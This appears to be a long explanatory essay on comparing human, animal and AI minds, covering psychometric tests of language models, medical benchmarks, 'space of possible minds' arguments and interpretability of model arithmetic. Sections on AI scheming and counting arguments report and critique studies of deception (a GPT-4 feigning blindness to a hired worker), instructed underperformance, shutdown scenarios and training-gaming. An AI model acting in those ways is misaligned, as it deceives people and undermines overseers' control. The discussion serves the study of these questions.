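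Morgan's canon guards against overestimating animal minds but not against underestimating them. For much of the 20th century, behaviourists studied lever-pressing while naturalists attributed complex behaviour to instinct, and neither group explained what animals did by beliefs or intentions. Researchers have since found complex cognition in apes, crows, octopuses and even honey bees. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes the earlier attitude as "an overly cautious denial" that came from a desire for rigour and a fear of anthropomorphism.

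Frans de Waal used the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see humanlike traits in other animals. He argued that if chimpanzees and humans behave alike in similar situations, the simplest explanation is that they inherited the same psychology from a common ancestor, which is more likely than their having evolved two different ones. The argument is stronger for apes than for octopuses, and it does not apply to AI systems, which share no ancestor with people. AI systems can learn from human writing, but whether that gives them a similar psychology needs a separate argument.

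In 2014 the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss introduced the word "anthropectomy" for wrongly cutting human qualities out of the description of an animal. They related the dispute over anthropomorphism to statistics, since researchers often start from the null hypothesis that an animal lacks a trait. If an experiment fails to reject that hypothesis, the question remains open, but researchers may still report that the trait is absent. For instance, an animal that ignores a mark on its face in a mirror may not recognise itself, or may not care about the mark.

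Some philosophers consider anthropomorphism a greater danger than the opposite error because people are naturally inclined to it. But the inclination varies. People tend to give fish little credit, partly because fish live underwater and are hard to interact with. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants overestimated ChatGPT on some problems and underestimated it on others. Always adjusting such estimates in the same direction would make some of these errors worse, so neither error should be the default worry. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Millière and Rathkopf quote, concluded that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

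### What an exam score means

Examiners design and adjust a test for a particular population. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving such a test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot was dead.

For a score to mean the same thing in two groups, the test must have a property called measurement invariance. In a simple model, a test-taker's answer to question *i* is

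*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait the test is meant to measure, αᵢ is the question's baseline, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and εᵢ is noise. The test is invariant if test-takers with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. If λᵢ is 0.8 for people but 0 for language models, the question reveals something about a person and nothing about a model. The baselines matter too, since a question should be equally hard for people and models of equal ability. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), how well models reproduce the human order of difficulty varies widely between subjects and tests.

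*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) points out that examiners refined medical licensing exams over decades by observing human candidates. A person who knows the treatment for a rare disease can presumably also hold a conversation and notice that someone looks ill, so a written exam need not test those abilities. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5 and three other models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national exam. The models can clearly answer such questions, but their scores don't establish whether they have the abilities that the exam leaves untested.

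*Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) compares models and general practitioners on the same tests. The models generally beat the doctors on multiple-choice questions but did worse on clinical cases, where the best model only matched doctors with less than five years' experience. Newer models may have closed this gap, but in this study a model and a doctor with the same exam score did not necessarily have the same clinical skill.

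Changing a test's format can expose a model's use of shortcuts, but it can also make the test harder for everyone. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 68 medical questions with "None of the other answers". DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81% to 43%. The researchers concluded that the models relied partly on familiar answer patterns. But no people took the altered test, and *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* cites evidence that such options make questions somewhat harder for students too. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists them among the flaws that can stop prepared students from showing what they know. Medical students would have to answer the same 68 questions to show how much of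 the drop is specific to AI.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) altered exam questions in several ways, and the best of the 21 models tested lost 28.4 percentage points in English and 31 in Polish. In one format, the model had to pick out every true statement from a list and got no credit for a partly correct set. A test-taker who judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole set right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Stricter scoring alone can therefore account for a large drop. But models do use some shortcuts. In earlier research that the paper cites, models that saw only the answer options, without the question, beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases. That is a fair objection to their exam scores, because doctors treating patients have no list of options to choose from.

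### What a personality score means

Personality questionnaires have no answer key, so it is even harder to tell what a model's score means. Suppose a questionnaire has two statements, "I talk a lot" and "I am quiet," each rated from 1 to 5. The scorer reverses the second rating, so that 4 counts as 2. A model that answers 4 to every statement then averages 3. In one reference sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, human averages ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across traits, so this model's score would look quite human even though its answers did not depend on the content.

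Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for humans. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores, although the questionnaires covered traits as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty. Models towards one end of this dimension more readily endorsed statements about feelings and bodily sensations, while those towards the other more readily endorsed socially desirable statements. A model's empathy score may therefore partly reflect how readily it describes itself as having feelings. This is only part of the explanation, because the six properties on which human raters judged the statements explained 22.1% of the differences in how closely statements were tied to the dimension.

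Other studies give reasons to distrust the scores. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that a model may show different traits when the topic or its instructions change. According to *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), models can recognise what a well-known questionnaire measures and give the approved answers. However, *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) mentions an earlier study in which a personality test had high reliability and validity for 8 of 18 models.

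A model's consistent account of itself is weak evidence of how it behaves, even when the questionnaire covers the habits of AI systems instead of human traits. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about such habits, including needless refusals and disclaimers, and had 25 models answer each one 30 times. Their answers were very consistent. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. The models' self-descriptions hardly matched these ratings (average correlation 0.09), while the human ratings and those of AI judges correlated at 0.51. For caution, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was negative (−0.14). The sample is too small to rule out a moderate link for any single trait, and wordiness may well have one (0.40).

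Inferences from AI to people raise the same problem. Wekenborg and colleagues have proposed piloting psychological treatments on language models before trials with patients. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) warns that these pilots could misdirect the trials if the model's response does not correspond to a process in people.

### Chimpanzees and AI scheming

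Some safety researchers test whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that this research repeats mistakes made in attempts to teach language to apes.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to be a phrase she had invented. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long, but it only repeated a request for an orange. When Terrace analysed recordings of Nim's sessions, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, much as Clever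 Hans's trainer had.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in a popular story about GPT-4, which supposedly hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test designed to keep bots out. A researcher had suggested the hiring website and done the browsing. They also criticise studies that lack controls. In one, a model gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after being told to, which may show only that models follow instructions. Sinister cover stories can also mislead. A model told both to complete a task at all costs and to shut down may do either. They compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert and then giving it information that another is better, where neither recommendation would alarm anyone.

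Finally, they object to words such as "pretending". A person who pretends has an identity of their own to return to, whereas a language model can play many roles. They compare the model to an actor whose performance as a gangster reveals little about what the actor wants.

One researcher behind several of the criticised studies largely agreed about anecdotes and controls, but replied that the need for controls depends on the claim. Controls are essential for showing how likely a model is to misbehave, but a single failure, however contrived the scenario, refutes the claim that a model always follows its developer's rules. The researcher also used the critics' own comparison to an actor to defend words like "belief" and "desire". If a model plays a character with beliefs and desires, those words describe the character correctly, and users mostly deal with one default character. This is a good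 defence of the vocabulary, but experimenters must then show that the character keeps the same goals when the scenario changes.

Gupta and colleagues likewise accept human-like terms and ask for evidence that matches the claim. They rescored the same model answers with different AI judges and cut-off rules, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that many experiments may show what models can do when prompted rather than what they tend to do, but still considers the behaviour concerning. Summerfield and colleagues reject the idea that high stakes justify a lower standard of evidence. Their position still allows for caution, because a government can prepare for a danger it thinks has a 10% chance of being real without claiming to have proved it.

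### A comparison with matched conditions

In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues compared people with language models on sentences with clauses inside other clauses. An invented example is "The dogs that the boy who the teachers like feeds are hungry." The verb "feeds" must agree with "boy", although "teachers" is nearer, and "are" must agree with "dogs" near the start. People did better than the models, which suggested that the models could not keep track of nested grammar as people do.

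Millière and Rathkopf describe how Andrew Lampinen re-examined this comparison in 2023. The human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences, with no explanation or examples. Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompt as a rough equivalent of the human preparation. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any in the human test.

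The scoring has to match as well. If people choose between "feeds" and "feed", the closest equivalent is to check which verb the model assigns a higher probability. Asking the model to explain the grammar would add the kind of obstacle that Hu and Frank found. Guessing between two verbs gives the right answer half the time, so a score of 60% is only slightly better than chance for a person or a model.

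The examples probably revealed the models' skill rather than taught it, since a few sentences are very little from which to learn nested agreement. If the examples did teach the skill, the people's training, which was more extensive, could have done the same. Lampinen's scores are therefore fairer for comparing models with people who had practised, though Lakretz and colleagues' original scores are still the right measure of how the models they tested handled such sentences without any preparation.

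## The argument that possible minds vary more than human minds do

A fair test can show that one model matches people at one task, but it gives little reason to expect that a system built differently will match them too. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue more generally that human minds are a small part of all possible minds, and therefore a poor guide to the rest.

### The space of possible minds

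The philosopher Aaron Sloman gave the idea its usual name in "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984). As Yampolskiy (2014) recounts in *The Universe of Minds*, Sloman asked researchers to survey what different "behaving systems" can do and explain the differences by how the systems work inside, rather than sort the world into things with minds and things without. He expected many sharp breaks between kinds of mind. He compared features such as whether a system can put off a goal, whether it can model other agents, and whether it has motives about its own motives, as a smoker does who wants to stop wanting cigarettes.

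The computer scientist Jon Doyle proposed a similar field in the 1980s. His *The Foundations of Psychology* contains almost nothing from modern psychology, because its subject is "all possible organizations for minds". In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) says Sloman's space includes the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people could build. He suggests that aspects of consciousness which occur together in humans might occur separately in a machine, which could then be aware of its surroundings but unable to suffer. The science writer Philip Ball wants people to stop measuring other minds against the human one. In the synopsis of a talk, also called *The Space of Possible Minds*, he warns that people who keep doing so may anthropomorphise AI and come to think of human thought as a mere algorithm.

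*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which minds can differ. A system might have abilities beyond any human's that people can still recognise. It might have goals that people do not share but can describe. Or it might organise its thinking around distinctions that humans do not make. A large difference in one respect need not bring a large difference in another. Deep Blue, for example, calculated far faster than any person, but anyone could state its goal.

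### Yudkowsky's argument

In 2008 Yudkowsky turned the idea into an argument about AI in a short essay, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. He wrote that asking what AIs will be like is a trick question, because people who ask it assume that AIs form a natural class as humans do. Two AI designs, he suggested, "might be less similar to each other than you are to a petunia". People and petunias at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. He pictured all humans as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds, inside larger regions for enhanced humans and whatever they might become. The rest of the map held even stranger minds.

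The argument has four premises:

1. All humans share one complex brain design, because sexual reproduction requires it.
2. Minds that can be described in a trillion bits or fewer number about two to the trillionth power.
3. A claim about all of these minds has that many chances to be false.
4. A claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true.

Two to the trillionth power is a number with about 301 billion digits. Yudkowsky concluded that people should resist saying that all minds do something or that no minds do. He thought people are tempted to make such claims because they imagine themselves in the other mind's place. Someone who would never spend a lifetime counting blades of grass thinks of reasons not to, and assumes that any mind would find them convincing.

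### Whether humans share one brain design

Yudkowsky had defended the first premise a day earlier in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. His argument is about complex adaptations, which are traits such as eyes that need many genes working together. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and each is independently present in 10% of the population. Only one individual in a million (0.1⁶) has all six. Individuals with only some of them get no benefit, so selection hardly favours the genes. The adaptation can evolve only if the genes spread one at a time, each after the genes it depends on have become common. By the time it is complete, nearly every member of the species has it. Birds of the same species may differ slightly in how smooth their feathers are, but they share complex adaptations such as wings.

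The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) had made the same argument in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. They used it to explain how human nature can be universal even though genetic variation makes every person biochemically unique.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that he had overstated the point. A gene can spread before the gene it depends on is nearly universal. If gene B raises reproductive success by 5% only in carriers who also have gene A, and 20% of the population has gene A, then gene B's average advantage is 1%, which can be enough for it to spread. Selection can also preserve differences. A few cheats may prosper among trusting people, but they do worse as cheating becomes common, so both types can persist. One reader suggested that some personality differences persist in this way. Yudkowsky allowed only one exception,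 for differences between the sexes.

These objections count against Yudkowsky's word "necessarily" more than against the broad claim that people share most of their complex mental machinery. The argument also gives a reason to expect more variety among machines, since engineers can change many parts of a design at once and evolution mostly can't. But similarity among humans does not show how much other possible minds differ from human ones.

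### Counting minds

Yampolskiy tries to count possible minds precisely. He treats a mind as a program that shows intelligence when it runs in a suitable body or simulated world. Every program is a string of binary digits, which can be read as a whole number, so each mind corresponds to a number. To prove that there are infinitely many minds, he imagines one whose favourite number is *N*, then a copy whose favourite number is *N* + 1, and so on. In another version of the proof, the first mind pauses for one nanosecond after each step of computation, the second for two, and so on.

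The proof is valid if a single fact is enough to make two minds different. But the number of possible minds doesn't measure how much they vary. An infinite series of minds that differ only in their favourite number could all think and want in the same way. Yampolskiy calls the differences between human minds trivial next to the infinite range of possible minds. By that reasoning, the differences within any finite collection of minds are trivial, even one that includes every AI system anyone will ever build.

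Yudkowsky avoided an infinite count by limiting descriptions to a trillion bits, but his total counts descriptions, and different descriptions can produce the same mind. If a program never reads its last 40 bits, the 2⁴⁰ strings (more than a trillion) that differ only in those bits all behave identically. Most strings also don't describe anything that anyone would call a mind. No general procedure can pick out the ones that do, because Rice's theorem shows that no method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Yampolskiy suggests testing each program for a limited time, but the limit would be arbitrary and might exclude very slow minds.

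There is also no agreed definition of a mind. Yampolskiy considers whether a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, could count as one of the smallest minds. One version needs only 22 instructions. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) define cognition as a capacity to sense, process and act on information, which even single cells have to some degree. They contrast this with views that require more, such as a nervous system or the use of symbols. Yudkowsky complained that people dismiss any unfamiliar system as not a mind "by definition". His complaint is fair, but counting minds still requires some definition.

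The number of possible minds is still large. Even if only one string in two to the 500-billionth power described a distinct mind, there would be two to the 500-billionth power distinct minds. A greater difficulty is that picturing human minds as a tiny dot among possible minds requires a measure of distance between minds, which the count does not provide. Solé and colleagues place living and artificial systems on maps with axes such as computational complexity, but say that the positions on their map of simple systems are only relative. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes the search for one way to measure all organisms and interactive machines as "a colossally difficult endeavour".

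Large parts of these maps are empty. Solé and colleagues attribute the gaps to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of current engineering. An empty region might therefore represent minds that nobody has built yet or minds that could not exist, and neither the maps nor a count of bit strings can show which.

### Claims about every mind

The third premise seems to imply that a claim about all minds is almost certain to be false because it has so many chances to fail. This would follow if the chances were independent. If each of *N* minds independently has probability *p* of being an exception, the claim is true with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. For 1,000 minds and a 1% chance each, that is about 1 in 23,000. But suppose the exceptions all depend on one shared fact, so that either all 1,000 minds are exceptions or none are. If the chance that they are exceptions is 1%,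 the claim is still 99% likely to be true.

Computability theory provides facts of this kind. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so no mind that is itself a program can do so either. This claim is true, even though it has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false. Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) lists physical constraints on any computer, including the speed of light and quantum noise. It also points out that some problems leave no room for improvement once they are completely solved. Checkers is one of these, so no mind can improve on perfect play, however strange or intelligent it is.

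Yudkowsky's essay allows for such cases, since he says that for almost any "logically consistent" property, some mind has it. But it can be hard to tell which properties are consistent. For example, a mind that always correctly announces its next action and always does something else is impossible, though it may sound merely perverse.

The same problem affects the fourth premise. However many candidate minds there are, none will have an impossible property, and one example is enough to show that a property is possible. For example, Deep Blue showed that a system can play excellent chess without enjoying it. The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, is a claim about what is possible, so it needs an argument that the combinations are consistent.

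Yampolskiy claims that some minds are too large for any human to understand fully. A human brain has a finite number of possible states, so it cannot have a separate state for each state of a sufficiently large mind. A human therefore cannot memorise all of the larger mind's states, but understanding often takes much less. A child can understand a machine that counts up to a hundred-digit number, although the machine passes through more states than anyone could list.

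### Which minds people build

We could not predict the next mind to be built even from a perfect count of possible minds. If only ten minds were possible, and one of them got bored while the other nine never did, the chance of building that one would still depend on the process that selects which mind gets built.

| Process | Probability of the mind that gets bored | Probability of each of the other nine | Forecast |
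|---|---|---|---|
| Picks every mind equally often | 10% | 10% | Probably never bored |
| Strongly favours one design | 91% | 1% | Probably gets bored |

Both forecasts concern the same ten minds. If we add 990 minds that never get bored, the chance of boredom under the first process falls to 0.1%. Under the second process, it stays at 91% if the new minds only share the 9% that the original nine had. Adding alternatives lowers the chance of boredom only if the process moves probability to them from the mind that gets bored.

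Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the emphasis on large numbers to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate that a working protein is extremely unlikely to assemble itself at random, and conclude that it could not have evolved. But evolution modifies proteins that already work. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could produce one from the other fairly easily. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and human data. Drawing a mind at random would be more like running a large untrained neural network, which would produce nothing or noise.

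The 2008 essay does not commit this error in its stated conclusion, because a warning against generalising about all minds does not require a view about which ones people will build. Gyges's criticism better fits some later statements, such as the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however people train it. That is a forecast, so it needs evidence about training. Gyges considers the counting intuition the core of their case, but Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from an analogy with evolution, which *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* discusses and rejects. The analogy might support the forecast even if the counting intuition cannot.

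### The dispute over counting arguments about training

A narrower version of the argument counts only the systems that would do well in training. In a report on scheming, the safety researcher Joe Carlsmith argued that an AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training so that it could pursue that goal later, while an AI that was not scheming would need fairly specific goals to do as well. In this sense there are "more" schemers, which may be a reason to expect training to produce one unless something favours the alternatives.

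In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network to add numbers of up to four digits, using only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, and a function that gets those 992 problems right can give any of these sums as its answer to a new problem, so only one in 19,999 such functions is right about any particular new problem. The network learned to add, although by Carlsmith's reasoning it should have failed on new problems.

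Neural networks can fit their training examples and still fail on new ones. Belrose and Pope describe experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do this. The networks classified the training examples almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though the bad networks lay close to the path it took. Training is evidently more likely to produce some of the functions that fit its examples than others.

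An even choice may not even be well defined. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) explains this with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about a circle with an equilateral triangle drawn inside it so that the corners touch the circle. If someone draws a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three ways to choose the chord:

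- Pick two points on the circle at random. If a corner of the triangle is at the first point, the chord is longer when the second falls on the arc between the other two corners. The chance is 1/3.
- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles. The chord is longer when the point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre. The chance is 1/2.
- Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord. The chord is longer when the point falls within a circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area. The chance is 1/4.

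Each method chooses evenly, but among different things, so the right answer depends on how the chord is drawn. Similarly, anyone who calls an AI's goal "random" has to say whether the choice is among goals, behaviours or settings of the network.

Defenders of counting replied that the parody should count a network's possible settings, not the rules it could learn. Training adjusts the settings, and simple rules correspond to more of them than complicated rules do. Suppose a tiny network has eight possible settings, of which five make it add correctly and the other three each produce a different wrong rule. Correct addition is one of four rules, or 25%, but it accounts for five of the eight settings, or 62.5%. Counting settings can therefore predict that networks will learn to add. Critics answered that the prediction then depends on how the rules are weighted, not on how many there are. For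 example, if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but an observer can still be confident that it comes up heads about 60% of the time.

Another reply is that scheming differs from bad arithmetic. A network that adds wrongly gives wrong answers as soon as someone tests it on new problems, but a capable schemer would give right answers throughout training whatever its goal was, so good results would be weak evidence about its goal. This is a serious difference, but the reply assumes that the system can already plan and deceive over long periods. Deception also takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story. The commenter who made this reply accepted that this counts against scheming, though perhaps very little.

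In a 2023 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training games corrected this. Both rules fitted the original games, and a small change in the training determined which one the program learned. Counting all the rules that fitted would not have predicted either result.

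Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody can't support so low a figure, because refuting an argument for a danger is not evidence that the danger is unlikely. They also argue that neural networks are biased against scheming, but only briefly. *Counting arguments in AI safety* takes the more moderate view that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the imagined set is from real training. In its example, very few of the sets of DNA that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet animals that intelligent often have legs because evolution favoured them. It is still uncertain how hard it would be to make AI training favour safe goals as strongly.

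### Human limits as the cause of human traits

A better reason to expect differences, which doesn't involve counting, is that systems with different limits face different problems and so may solve them differently. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces many features of human thought to three limits: people have little time to learn, a single brain to compute with, and no way to copy what they know directly into another brain.

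The shortage of time explains why people learn from few examples. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived, and even a lifetime gives a person less than a million hours of experience. People therefore rely on strong inductive biases, which are all the factors other than data that influence what a learner concludes. Developers can often give a machine more data instead. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to speaking nonstop for more than 5,000 years.

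The length of a life also affects how long it is worth exploring new options. Suppose a familiar restaurant gives a diner 6 units of enjoyment per meal, and a new one is equally likely to give 2 or 9. With one meal left, the familiar restaurant is better, because the new one gives 5.5 on average. With ten meals left, the diner should try the new one and then keep to whichever is better, which gives 73 units on average, compared with 60 from staying with the familiar one. Griffiths uses this principle to explain why people explore more as children. An AI whose copies shared their discoveries could have reason to go on exploring for much longer.

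People break problems into parts because they have limited computation. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have so little pattern that Griffiths describes them as entries in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They use memorised sequences and intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and a short booklet can explain the whole method. Some moves by AI systems have seemed alien to Go experts because the experts could not see what goal the moves served. The programs chose those moves for a small expected advantage many moves later.

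Griffiths describes choosing a method as a trade-off between the value of the resulting decision and the amount of thinking it takes. Suppose a quick rule leads to a result worth 8, minus 1 for the thinking involved, while a full search leads to a result worth 10, minus 5. A person should use the quick rule, for a net value of 7 compared with 5. If the deduction for thinking is a tenth as large for a machine, the machine should search, for a net value of 9.5 compared with 7.9. Both choose sensibly, though the person will make mistakes that the machine avoids.

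Finally, people cannot copy their knowledge directly, so they need language, teaching and lasting institutions to pass it on. Developers can copy what one machine has learned to another, so machines need not depend on these in the same way.

This account allows for machines to have limits too. *Less is More* (2025) notes that language models need heavy computing resources to answer quickly, and that their training can take weeks. Yampolskiy adds that any physical mind must use shortcuts on most hard problems because it cannot try every possibility. Griffiths is right that subgoals would be unnecessary with enough computation, but no real Go program can search every line to the end of the game. Real machines and people therefore differ in how much they need shortcuts, and the difference may shrink on harder problems. A machine may also have a human trait for some other reason, such as learning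 it from people.

Griffiths's account also implies that machines should resemble people where they share human limits. A space probe far from Earth would have limited power, slow communication and little time to wait for instructions, so its designers might give it some human-like ways of thinking. A system that has to learn a new user's preferences from a few examples shares at least one human limit. Researchers can check these predictions about particular machines.

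The large number of possible minds supports only Yudkowsky's closing warning against assuming that every mind must work in one way. The warning applies equally to people who expect any AI to get bored or resentful and to people who expect any AI to be incomprehensible. Either expectation could be right about a particular system, but the evidence would have to come from how people built that system, what they trained it on and what it does.

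## How far animals and AI systems differ from humans in practice

To learn how much actual minds differ, researchers can compare humans with animals whose intelligence evolved separately and with existing AI systems. Arguments about possible minds can't establish this. Both comparisons show striking differences and similarities, and how different the minds appear often depends on what the researchers measure.

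### Octopuses and crows

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was probably a small worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago, so octopus intelligence evolved almost entirely separately from ours. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms. In 2001 German Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an octopus's arm and its brain, then stimulated the arm, which extended much as it does in an intact animal. The arm can apparently control the details of the movement without the brain working out every bend.

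In an experiment that Tamar Gutnick and colleagues published in 2011, octopuses learned to steer one arm through a maze to food they could see. Part of the route was out of the water, so the arm could not follow a chemical trail, and the brain must have guided it by sight. This result counts against the claim, sometimes made in popular accounts, that each arm has a mind of its own.

Octopuses also bring food to their mouths in a surprisingly human way, stiffening a boneless arm into segments with a bend that works like an elbow. Sumbre's group found that this bend forms where two waves of muscle activity meet, one from the body and the other from the food, whereas in people the skeleton fixes the position of the elbow. The movements are alike, probably because a limb with few joints is easier to control, but the mechanisms have little in common.

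Crows are closer relatives, and our last common ancestor with them lived about 320 million years ago, but their brains are laid out differently. In mammals, the outer part of the brain is a sheet with up to six layers. In birds, most of the corresponding neurons lie in clusters. For much of the 20th century anatomists took this difference as a sign that birds acted mainly on instinct, but New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs. In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight young ravens, which belong to the crow family, a set of tests designed for apes. By four months old, the ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the tests, though not on the spatial ones.

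Bird and mammal brains may be more alike than they look. A raven's forebrain is so densely packed with neurons that it has about as many as the forebrains of some monkeys. A 2020 study of pigeons and owls also found wiring that resembles the layered circuits of mammals. The similar abilities of birds and mammals may therefore come partly from similar circuits.

Octopuses and crows show that evolution can produce similar abilities in brains with different large-scale designs. They don't show how often this happens, because researchers chose to study them after noticing how clever they are. Both animals also share much with humans that AI systems lack, such as neurons and a body that needs food.

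### Four things to compare

The octopus's "elbow" moves like a human elbow but works by a different mechanism. Claims that an AI system is human-like are ambiguous in the same way, because they can rest on any of four comparisons.

| What researchers compare | What counts as a match | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Both give the same answers | Whether they fail on the same questions, and how they get their answers |
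| Errors | Both fail on the same questions | Whether the failures have the same cause |
| Internal representations | Both treat the same things as similar | What they do with that information |
| Algorithms | Both go through the same steps | Whether they would do so on other tasks |

Comparing errors requires a correction for chance. Suppose a person and a program each identify 90% of photographs correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the photographs and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. Only a figure above 82% is evidence that they tend to fail on the same photographs. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues applied this correction to the image-recognition networks of the time and found that the networks' errors matched people's only slightly more often than expected by chance, but matched one another's much more often. Networks later trained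 on far more images matched people's errors more closely.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Comparing algorithms is much harder, because researchers must find out what happens inside the system. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to do this for the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for "features", patterns of activity that correspond to some recognisable property, and traced how they affected one another as the model added 36 and 59.

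They found two routes working in parallel, neither of which carried a 1. One estimated the size of the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other dealt only with the last digits, having in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

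*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the fuller technical account in Anthropic's online series Transformer Circuits Thread, gives evidence that the last-digit feature affects the model's answers. The same feature was active when the model completed a reference to an academic journal, which required calculating the year from the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

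When asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation was more human-like than the method it had used. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

People also give wrong accounts of their own methods, so a model's doing so is not in itself a sign of an alien mind. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described many experiments in which people gave plausible but mistaken reasons for what they had done. People also estimate sums and memorise single-digit addition, so the parts of the model's method are familiar even if the combination is not. The tracing technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it may have missed other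 routes.

Another model, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, adds in a stranger way, according to *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It represents each number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each remainder is a position on a circle, like that of a clock hand. To add 8 and 6, the model adds the remainders on each circle separately and gets 0 on the circle for 2 and 4 on the circles for 5 and 10. Together with the circle for 100, these positions identify 14.

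The researchers could change the month in Llama's answer by changing the positions on the circles, although they had to make the signals many times stronger than normal. Other researchers have found circular representations of numbers in several language models. Models can evidently resemble one another in ways that have no known counterpart in people.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text often reads like a person thinking aloud, but it is itself an output, so it is weak evidence of how the model computes its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports research in which removing half of this text barely reduced a model's performance.

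### When the right answer is improbable

Researchers can also predict a system's errors from its training. Griffiths, who traced features of human thought to human limits, helped apply the same approach to language models. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

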